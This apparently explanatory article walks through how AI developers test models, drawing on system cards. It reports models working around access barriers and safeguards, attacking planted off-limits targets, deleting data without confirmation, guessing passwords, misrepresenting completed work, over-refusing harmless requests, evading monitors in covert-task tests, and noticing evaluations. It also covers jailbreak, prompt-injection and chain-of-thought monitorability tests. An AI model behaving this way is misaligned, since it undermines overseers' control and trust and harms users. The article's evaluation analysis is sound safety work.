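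OpenAI tests health advice with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own grading criteria. Long replies tend to meet more of the criteria even when they are less useful, so OpenAI now deducts points for replies over 2,000 characters. On the version for clinicians, Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment.

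A model can also have a weakness that its total score doesn't show. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored about the same as GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, but OpenAI found that the newer model was worse at asking for information the user had left out. In medicine, that could matter more than a point or two on the benchmark.

OpenAI tests for factual errors with three sets of prompts: ordinary fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. A language model with web access checks the replies. OpenAI measures the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one error.

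The Astra card covers only conversations in which users flagged an error. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. Part of that gain may come from the choice of conversations, since they all contain earlier models' mistakes and a new model would probably make different ones.

### Jailbreaks

A fixed jailbreak test replays a stored set of attacks against each new model. It is easy to run and repeat, but the result depends heavily on where the attacks came from. In OpenAI's fixed test, Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks in the "high risk" biology category and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. Sol's low score was built into the test, because OpenAI had instructed its attacker models to produce prompts that would beat earlier GPT models, so the score doesn't mean Sol was nearly defenseless in ordinary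 use. Astra's score could be too high if it had learned to resist these particular attackers in training, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data.

In an adaptive test, the attacker changes its approach based on the model's replies. OpenAI's version runs over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models here too. I'm inclined to trust this result more than the fixed one because OpenAI kept these attackers out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones it trained on.

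Adaptive tests are also harder to score, because over many attempts a single mistake by the automated grader can make a successful defense count as a failure. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on one such test, but OpenAI called the result "directional rather than definitive".

In cybersecurity, Anthropic checks whether an attack achieves its goal. A helpful-only model acts as the attacker and can call the protected model up to 400 times. It can see when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An attack counts only if an automated check confirms the result, such as the encryption of a victim's files, so a reply that merely sounds dangerous is not enough. Attacks on Opus 5 rarely succeeded.

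### Agents and prompt injection

When a model can take actions, testers have to check what it does as well as what it writes. An agent could carry out a harmful task and end with an acceptable message, so OpenAI grades both its actions and its final response.

Anthropic tests Claude Code, its programming agent, for over-refusal as well as for compliance with malicious requests. It gives the agent 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and runs each ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and completed 91.55% of the permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 89.00% and completed 99.82%. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious ones least often.

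In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone other than the user gives the agent hidden instructions, so the user may have no harmful intent. Testers measure how often the agent obeys these instructions. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra's robustness was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's.

OpenAI also used automated attacks of this kind to train Astra, so an outside test is a useful check. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tried 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's, which is still a large improvement. The two tests measure different things because Gray Swan's estimate allows repeated attempts, but I expect it to be the better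 guide to attacks that OpenAI didn't design.

Agents that run all day process far more untrusted text. To test dots, OpenAI simulated an inbox of 500 emails, 166 of them attacks that tried to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails across 100 runs succeeded.

### The bare model and the deployed system

Most of these results describe the model without its surrounding safeguards. OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful requests this way to make sure that the model's own behavior is good enough. But ChatGPT users get the model together with classifiers that can block a reply, so the test scores may overstate the harm that reaches them.

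Anthropic reports many results twice, once for the model over the API (the interface that other companies use to build on Claude) without a system prompt, and once with the system prompt from claude.ai. The prompt raised Opus 5's score on long self-harm conversations from 69% to 90%, and on child safety from 86% to 99%. Both versions leave out the real-time classifiers, so even the claude.ai figures don't measure the complete product.

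Scores with and without added protections are both useful. A company that builds on the API may add no protections of its own, so the score without them may be closer to what its users get. Comparing the two scores also shows how much depends on the added protections. In Anthropic's browser test, 29.7% of injection attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without added protections. None succeeded with auto mode, which scans incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. If an attacker found a way around auto mode, the model itself would offer much less protection.

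Developers can also use added safeguards to excuse a model that does worse on its own. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on sexual content and gore. For sexual content, OpenAI pointed to a separate system meant to keep graphic material from reaching users. For gore, the only extra protections it mentioned were for users who may be under 18.

Safeguards can cause over-refusal that a test of the model alone won't detect. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test without a system prompt, but in the released product, classifiers sent queries on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that it would sometimes affect harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported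 that two months later, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

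## How do developers test whether the model itself behaves as intended?

A model can cause harm without a malicious user. An agent tidying a database may delete too much, or report that it ran tests when it didn't. Developers look for this kind of behavior through alignment assessment, which measures a model's propensity, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. They check whether the model deceives users, exceeds its authority, cheats on tasks or works around restrictions.

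Capability tests measure the most a model can do, so a single success can settle the question. Propensity tests measure how often a model behaves a certain way, so testers need to run the version that will ship many times, in situations close to its real work. If they steer the model too strongly toward a behavior, the result means little, because a model that lies when told to lie may only be following instructions. A test that finds no bad behavior is also hard to interpret, since it may not have included the situation that would trigger it. Developers therefore combine several methods that miss different problems.

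### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one model probes another and a third grades the transcripts. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 5 in three steps:

1. Staff prepared about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They cover attempts at misuse, opportunities to misbehave with high or low stakes, and routine work.
2. An investigator model acted out each scenario. It wrote the system prompt, played the user, and either invented the results of the target's tools or gave it real tools in a sandbox. It could also rewind and try something else, so one session might contain dozens of conversations.
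3. A judge model, Claude Mythos 5, scored each transcript on several dozen traits, from deceiving the user to condescension.

Each scenario ran twice, which produced about 3,200 sessions per model. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every trait, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. They don't show how often a customer would encounter the behavior.

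Opus 5 had better overall alignment scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and cooperated with misuse less than any of them. However, it ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5 did. In one session, Opus 5 was reminded to get the user's confirmation in the current turn before deleting any data, but it treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. In September, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, had regressed slightly in overall misaligned behavior.

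The audit also found that the complete system scored slightly worse on some traits than Opus 5 alone. This is because the older Opus 4.8, which is less aligned, may answer when a classifier blocks Opus 5. Anthropic still thinks the complete system is safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing damage when it misbehaves.

As in Anthropic's test for political bias, the testing models are also Claude models and may share the target's blind spots. The audit also has gaps in coverage. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft honest but noted that it omitted how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. Early internal measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on those agents' claims without checking them.

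### Barriers and planted temptations

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra relies more on tests that each target one kind of misbehavior. These are the main results as first published, and OpenAI has since updated some of the tests.

| Behavior counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking a way around an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get around a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
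| Attacking a planted, off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The barrier test begins just after the model has run into a restriction during a task, such as an access-denied error, which it should respect. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off outer safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts, but even Astra's rate is high.

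The refusal test uses a feature of Codex in which a second model reviews risky commands and can block them. When a command is blocked, the first model receives a message with instructions not to try anything substantively similar. In most of its failures, Sol tried something similar anyway, but it failed far less often than on the barrier test. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that models are more likely to obey an explicit prohibition than an implied one.

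The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found the same pattern in tests that OpenAI includes in the card. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

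A honeypot is a planted temptation that tests whether a model will cheat when it can't make progress honestly. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and hid a second copy of the prize for solving them in the infrastructure around the test. To get that copy, the model had to attack a system outside its assignment. One model, Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. Another model, Astra, never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

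OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident, in which similar problems were central. It deliberately chose nearly impossible tasks, so Sol's score doesn't describe its behavior in normal use. Astra's score of zero is also limited evidence, because the test had only two planted targets and Astra's reasoning often turned to whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model may avoid a trap only because it suspects one.

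In the message board test, the model has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach only a simulated message board, where posts instruct it to take improper actions, such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%, but Astra never followed those instructions.

The office tests place the model in applications for email, messaging and sales, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, but in only 7.4% when it was given OpenAI's rules on when to ask for approval. Many of Sol's unauthorized transactions were therefore probably due to poor judgment about when to ask. The rules made less difference to Astra, and its rate of leaking data was about 4% with or without them.

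OpenAI built the barrier and refusal tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. The company penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions on other training tasks, so Astra's gains on these tests are some evidence that this training generalizes to new situations.

### Deception

A false statement is deceptive only if the model has information indicating that it is false, so tests of deception differ from tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI gives the model coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, then checks its final report for false claims about what it did or verified. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the model gets a question that requires a web search but has no working search tool. Sol failed to disclose this problem ten times as often as Astra.

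Anthropic uses MASK, a public benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. Opus 5 contradicted itself slightly more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but less often than the other models in the comparison. Anthropic also gives the model a dataset with a planted flaw, or code that handles the data badly, and checks whether it warns the user. Opus 5 noticed the problem every time, so this test can no longer measure improvement.

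### Training data

Targeted tests find only what their designers thought to look for, but the records of the enormous number of tasks a model attempts during training may contain unexpected behavior. For Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Opus 4.8 summarized the transcripts, then summarized the summaries, looking for behavior that was either common, or rare but notable. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

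The clearest problem was that Opus 5 gave confident answers that its own reasoning didn't support. In one episode, the model guessed the answer to a puzzle about a folded cube because it looked familiar, then told the user it had compared the diagonals on the faces. In another, it settled on a score of 0.85 several times in its reasoning and then submitted 0.82 without explanation. It also tended to do more than the user asked, such as fixing a bug when the user wanted only an explanation.

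Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model was pursuing unexpected goals of its own. This finding is useful because of the volume of material reviewed, but a summary can easily miss a subtle pattern. Training also rewards high scores on tasks that are often graded automatically, so a habit of guessing what the grader wants may show up more during training than with a real customer.

### Internal use

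Developers let their own staff use a model before release, which produces evidence from real work. Staff and outside pilot users told Anthropic that Opus 5 made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data. Staff added that it often retracted these claims dramatically. Some found early snapshots condescending.

Anthropic also runs automated monitors over its internal traffic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs), Opus 5 or an earlier snapshot tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. For example, an early snapshot accidentally lost its login to a service and started guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an aim of its own. The monitors found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly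 malicious actions or long-term evasion of oversight.

This figure is consistent with the much higher rates in OpenAI's barrier test, even apart from the difference in models, because every run of that test starts with an obstacle, while most completions in ordinary work don't involve one. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 incidents in every million completions, and the true rate may be higher because the monitors count only the behavior they can detect.

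Internal monitoring is a safeguard as well as a source of evidence. OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitoring system can page staff, who can stop the work.

### The model's internal activity

A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer, so Anthropic looks at the numerical activity inside the model while it works. A tool called a natural language autoencoder translates this activity into short English descriptions. A Claude model then compares the descriptions with what the tested model wrote.

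In one example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and mention the overlap. At that moment, the tool produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. In another case, the model got around a block on deleting rows from a live database. The descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved this, but the user hadn't.

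Findings like these would be hard to get any other way, but they can't show how common the behavior is. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts its monitors had already flagged, and the activity came from an early snapshot. The descriptions are also translations of that activity and may be wrong.

The method has since become more systematic. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports the share of audit transcripts in which the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). For awareness of being tested, the share was 43%, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, which readers would need to know to adjust the other scores.

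### Can monitors read the model's reasoning?

Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers use monitors to read it because actions alone are sometimes ambiguous. If a model does poor work on a safety research project, for example, its reasoning may be the only way to tell whether it made an honest mistake or failed on purpose. Developers therefore measure how much information a monitor can extract from the reasoning, a property called monitorability.

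In OpenAI's main test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor sees only the first model's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. OpenAI compares the monitor's answers with the known truth. The score reflects both how often the monitor catches real cases and how often it raises false alarms.

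OpenAI reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's reasoning generally gave the monitor less useful information, largely because Astra produced less reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also did worse overall on Astra than on Sol, though those that saw only actions did better. Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to try. The Stack reported that the UK AI Security Institute independently found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

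OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. But some of the evidence for that claim depends on readable reasoning. In its deployment simulation, which replays past coding tasks with the new model, OpenAI judged misbehavior from the chain of thought. Astra received fewer flags than Sol, possibly in part because its reasoning revealed less. Tests that count actions, such as attacks on a planted target, are less affected by this problem. OpenAI says it won't let readability decline past some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned.

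Anthropic tests whether a model could misbehave in secret. This is a capability test, but the alignment assessment depends on it because a model that was good enough at hiding its misbehavior could pass every other test. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, Anthropic tells the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 5 succeeded about 4–5% of the time, moderately more often than earlier Opus models but much less often than Mythos Preview.

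Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines these kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second claim rests on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and two arguments about training. In July, Anthropic called the alignment risk from Opus 5 "very low". By September, its card for Opus 5.5 called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", following the August report.

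### Model welfare

Anthropic's cards also assess what welfare the model might have. Anthropic considers it possible, though highly uncertain, that current or future models are moral patients, meaning that their experiences or interests matter for their own sake. The assessment covers the model's choices, the emotions it expresses and its statements about its situation.

For Opus 5, an automated interviewer questioned the model on 41 topics, such as consciousness, control over its own situation and the retirement of old models. The interviewer held about 25 interviews on each topic, varying its style and persona. When a question touched on something potentially negative, the model rated its feelings from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Opus 5 averaged 4.66, slightly higher than any other model compared. To test how suggestible the model was, Anthropic used interviewers who pushed for positive or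 negative answers. The model's average rating differed by 0.58 points between the two kinds of interviewer.

Developers also test which options a model chooses. Opus 5 tended to pick beneficial tasks over harmful ones when offered pairs of tasks, and it liked puzzles with tight constraints. Anthropic also made it choose between being more helpful and getting some change in its own circumstances, such as a say in the development of its successor. Opus 5 chose the change 41% of the time, more than any earlier model tested. But it often argued that the change would benefit users too, and the figure falls to 26% without those responses. It almost never chose a change that would cause people more than a brief annoyance.

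Finally, Anthropic measures expressed emotion in training and in use. On claude.ai, 3.8% of Opus 5's conversations showed negative emotion, nearly always because a task was going badly. Extreme outbursts were rare but occurred in training. On one probability problem with two defensible answers, the model changed its answer 30 times and filled its reasoning with "ARGH".

The main doubt is whether a model's reports about itself describe anything real. Training shapes how a model talks about itself, and a model that had only learned to sound content would also give consistently positive answers. Opus 5 raised this concern itself, calling its self-reports unreliable in 96.9% of interview responses and saying in 74.1% that it might be positive only because of its training. Anthropic considers the concern valid but doesn't treat these statements as evidence of self-knowledge, since the model may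 have learned them from discussions in its training data.

Some answers also depend on what the model has just read. In the automated interviews, Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient at 41% on average. In three longer interviews with a researcher, where it had access to internal documents, it gave 15–35%. Anthropic suspects that the model anchored on the lower figures in Mythos 5's card, which it had seen.

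Anthropic found no cause for acute concern about Opus 5, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November assessment of Mythos 5.2 contained few surprises. Anthropic now interviews model snapshots at regular intervals during training and tries to remove unnecessary causes of distress from training tasks. When researchers discussed this with Opus 5, its responses included the objection that the changes might reduce the expression of distress without affecting whatever underlies it, and Anthropic has no reliable way to check whether this happens.

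## What do the numbers in a report mean?

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 0.708 on gore for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the share of replies that an automated grader judged to comply with OpenAI's gore policy. The policy covers graphic or gratuitous gore but not violent roleplay, so a reply can be violent and still pass. OpenAI used deliberately hard prompts and left the product's outer safeguards off. A score of 0.708 would mean something quite different with a broader policy, easier prompts or the safeguards on.

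A rate also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. OpenAI found serious misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra in 0.063% of simulated coding tasks. These figures can't be used to rank the models, even though Astra's is at least six times as high, because a completion is a single output and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task.

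### How hard the prompts are

Hard prompts exaggerate some kinds of failure far more than others. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real ChatGPT replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence (now called gore) | 16.9% | 13.7 |
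| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The failure rate for violence is more than 1,200 times higher on the hard prompts than in real use, while for sexual content it is about 60 times higher. Sexual content has a lower failure rate than violence on the hard prompts but causes eight times as many failures in real use, probably because users ask for it much more often. The last two rows show the opposite problem, since GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on extremism but still failed occasionally with real users.

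### Who does the grading

To grade hundreds of thousands of replies, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with a separate set of instructions for each kind of misbehavior.

Even a very accurate grader can give misleading counts of rare events. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the harmless replies, which adds another 10. Half of its flags are wrong, even though it grades 99.99% of replies correctly. If the next model misbehaves half as often, the flags fall from 20 to 15, so a 50% drop in misbehavior looks like a 25% drop.

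Two graders in the same test can also measure different things. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could tell from GPT-5.4's reasoning that a hint had influenced its answer. In many cases the reasoning mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged this. A second grader found no effect on the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. The model's score for readable reasoning fell substantially, though OpenAI thinks much of the fall came from this mismatch. OpenAI dropped the test from future cards until it could improve the grading.

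Human review helps, but if people check only the flagged cases, it can lower a misbehavior rate and can't raise it, because nobody looks for cases the grader missed. When OpenAI tested its always-on agents, the dots, one run was flagged for trying to get around a blocked command. OpenAI reviewed the run by hand and found that the flag was a false positive.

### Averages, best attempts and worst cases

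Models give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, so a tester has to decide how to combine several attempts. Cards often use shorthand for this:

- **pass@1** is the average success rate of a single attempt.
- **cons@32** is consensus over 32 attempts: the model answers 32 times and its most common answer counts.
- **Best of n** gives credit if any of n attempts succeeds.
- **Worst case over n** gives credit only if all n attempts go well. OpenAI uses it for adaptive jailbreak tests.

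A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time earns 0.7 points on average under pass@1 but nearly always gets full credit under cons@32. The choice of metric can therefore affect whether a model crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which uses cons@32, and was about half a question short of the 80% threshold.

The right measure depends on the threat. Best of n suits hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works and discard the failures. It suits laboratory advice less well, since a novice with 32 different answers may not know which one to follow.

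The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple if each attempt is independent. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Gray Swan's rates of at least one success in 15 prompt injection attempts were 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt is about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol.

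These per-attempt rates would be correct only if every scenario were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent. Neither is likely. Gray Swan's figure is an average across different harmful behaviors, some of which are presumably much easier to induce than others, and an attack that fails once may fail again for the same reason. In an extreme case, the first attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and no attempt would ever succeed in the rest, so the single-attempt and 15-attempt rates would both be 8.5%. The true average for one attempt against Astra could therefore be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

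This uncertainty matters most when someone extrapolates to more attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of success against Astra within 100 attempts would be 45%, while in the extreme case it stays at 8.5%. Measuring the risk from an attacker who makes many attempts therefore requires a test that includes many attempts.

Converting rates is still useful as a rough check. In OpenAI's own prompt injection test, Astra failed on 0.21% of queries and Sol on 3.77%. At those rates, the chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts would be about 3% for Astra and 44% for Sol. Gray Swan's figures are higher for Astra and lower for Sol, so the tests must differ in more than the number of attempts, probably in the attacks they use.

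Worst-case scores fall quickly as the number of attempts grows. A model that resists 99% of attacks has a 61% chance of resisting 50 in a row. Grading errors add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of safe replies as harmful, a perfect model will appear to fail a 100-attempt test 39% of the time.

### Is a difference real?

Scores from small test sets vary more by chance. The 95% margin of error on a score *p* from *n* prompts is about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 80% has a margin of about 4 points with 400 prompts and 10 points with 60.

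Cards don't always give the number of prompts, but a reader can sometimes work it out from the scores. The gore scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table include 0.800, 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585, which are all multiples of 1/65 after rounding, so the test probably has 65 prompts. If so, Sol failed six more prompts than GPT-5.5 (0.708 against 0.800), a difference that chance could easily produce. Terra scored 0.600, which means 13 more failures than GPT-5.5 and is harder to attribute to chance.

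Even a large test can produce few events to compare. OpenAI replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model received 42 flags for serious misbehavior and the old one received 66, which OpenAI describes as a 36% reduction.

If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, each of the 108 flags would be equally likely to belong to either one. Chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 66, in either direction, about 2.6% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to about 57%.

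The coin-toss test makes simplifying assumptions. Both models attempted the same tasks, and if both were flagged on some of them, the evidence for a difference is slightly stronger than the 2.6% figure indicates. The evidence is weaker if several flags came from near-identical tasks.

Astra's result is more convincing. It drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those two models had the same true rate, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 5,000 tries. Astra's reduction was also larger than GPT-6 Sol's, at 53% against 36%, but this doesn't show that Astra is better behaved than GPT-6 Sol. If their true rates were the same, a gap as large as the one between Astra's 34 flags and GPT-6 Sol's 42 would occur about a quarter of the time.

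A percentage may be based on very few events. In one of OpenAI's monitoring tests, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared harder to monitor than GPT-5.5 when it promised to keep working in the background, which it couldn't do. This was mainly because Sol made such promises much less often, so each of its scores was based on only two to five cases. OpenAI calls the apparent decline in monitorability highly uncertain.

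### What zero means

The true rate can be above zero even when a test finds no events. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one event.

These are some of the zeros in the OpenAI card for Astra and the dots, with the highest true rate that each is consistent with at the 95% level:

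| Test | Trials | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dots ignoring an explicit change of permission | 17 | 16% |
| Dots misled by planted hints | 151 | 2.0% |
| Dots obeying an attack email refined over many attempts | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Astra pursuing a broader misaligned plan while coding | 54,218 | 0.006% |

OpenAI gives the second result as 0.00%, which looks much more precise than 151 tasks can justify. The last result is far stronger evidence of a low rate, but it is still consistent with about 55 incidents per million tasks.

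What counts as a trial also matters. The 2,638 attack emails came from 100 chains, and in each chain an attacker kept rewriting one email. Emails in the same chain resemble one another, so the 2,638 emails provide less information than the same number of unrelated attacks would. Counting each chain as one trial gives a limit of 3% per chain.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI uses deployment simulation to estimate how often users will encounter a problem. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

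1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, stripped of identifying details. Cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the graders' instructions and count each known kind of misbehavior. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

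The last step is unusual because most results in a system card don't come with a prediction that anyone can check. The replayed conversations are real, so they contain few clues that the model is being tested.

#### How accurate the forecasts are

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Their forecasts of misbehavior rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

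The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7.

A simple guess that nothing would change was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this guess in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but this comparison favors the simulation because a guess of "no change" is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

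Some errors were large. For example, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In this misbehavior, the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging because developers have more control over the simulator than over what users ask.

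#### The GPT-5.6 forecasts

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 and forecast 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies, with about the same overall amount of forbidden content as GPT-5.5. Two categories changed significantly. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

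"Significantly" here refers to Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. OpenAI called a change significant if that probability was below 10%, and it made no correction for testing many categories. If a developer tests ten unrelated categories this way and nothing has changed, there is a 65% chance that at least one will look significant. A lenient test makes sense for detecting problems, since missing a real one is worse than investigating a false alarm. It is less suitable for showing improvement, so I would treat the mental health result with some caution.

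OpenAI also gives median error factors of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, such as misrepresenting completed work. Both come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's real rates. They measure how faithful the simulator is, but not how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts are, since a new model may attract different users or questions. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

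The forecast *changes* may be more reliable than the forecast rates. OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out.

#### Agents and rare events

Simulating an agent is harder because it acts on files and services that have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and records of past tool responses.

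To check realism, a third model sees a real and a simulated version of the same task and guesses which is real. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated version as real half the time. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, adding these resources raised that rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. The rate for OpenAI's simulation of Astra was 42.6%, so the simulation was good but still detectable.

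There is some evidence that the agent forecasts work. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol.

The method is of little use for very rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so targeted tests are still necessary for failures this rare.

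### Comparing scores from different cards

Comparing a model's score in one card with its successor's score in the next can get even the direction of change wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.4 on HealthBench, its test of health advice. In July, it reported 57.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the July card also contains a new score of 54.0% for GPT-5.4, so Sol scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a like-for-like basis.

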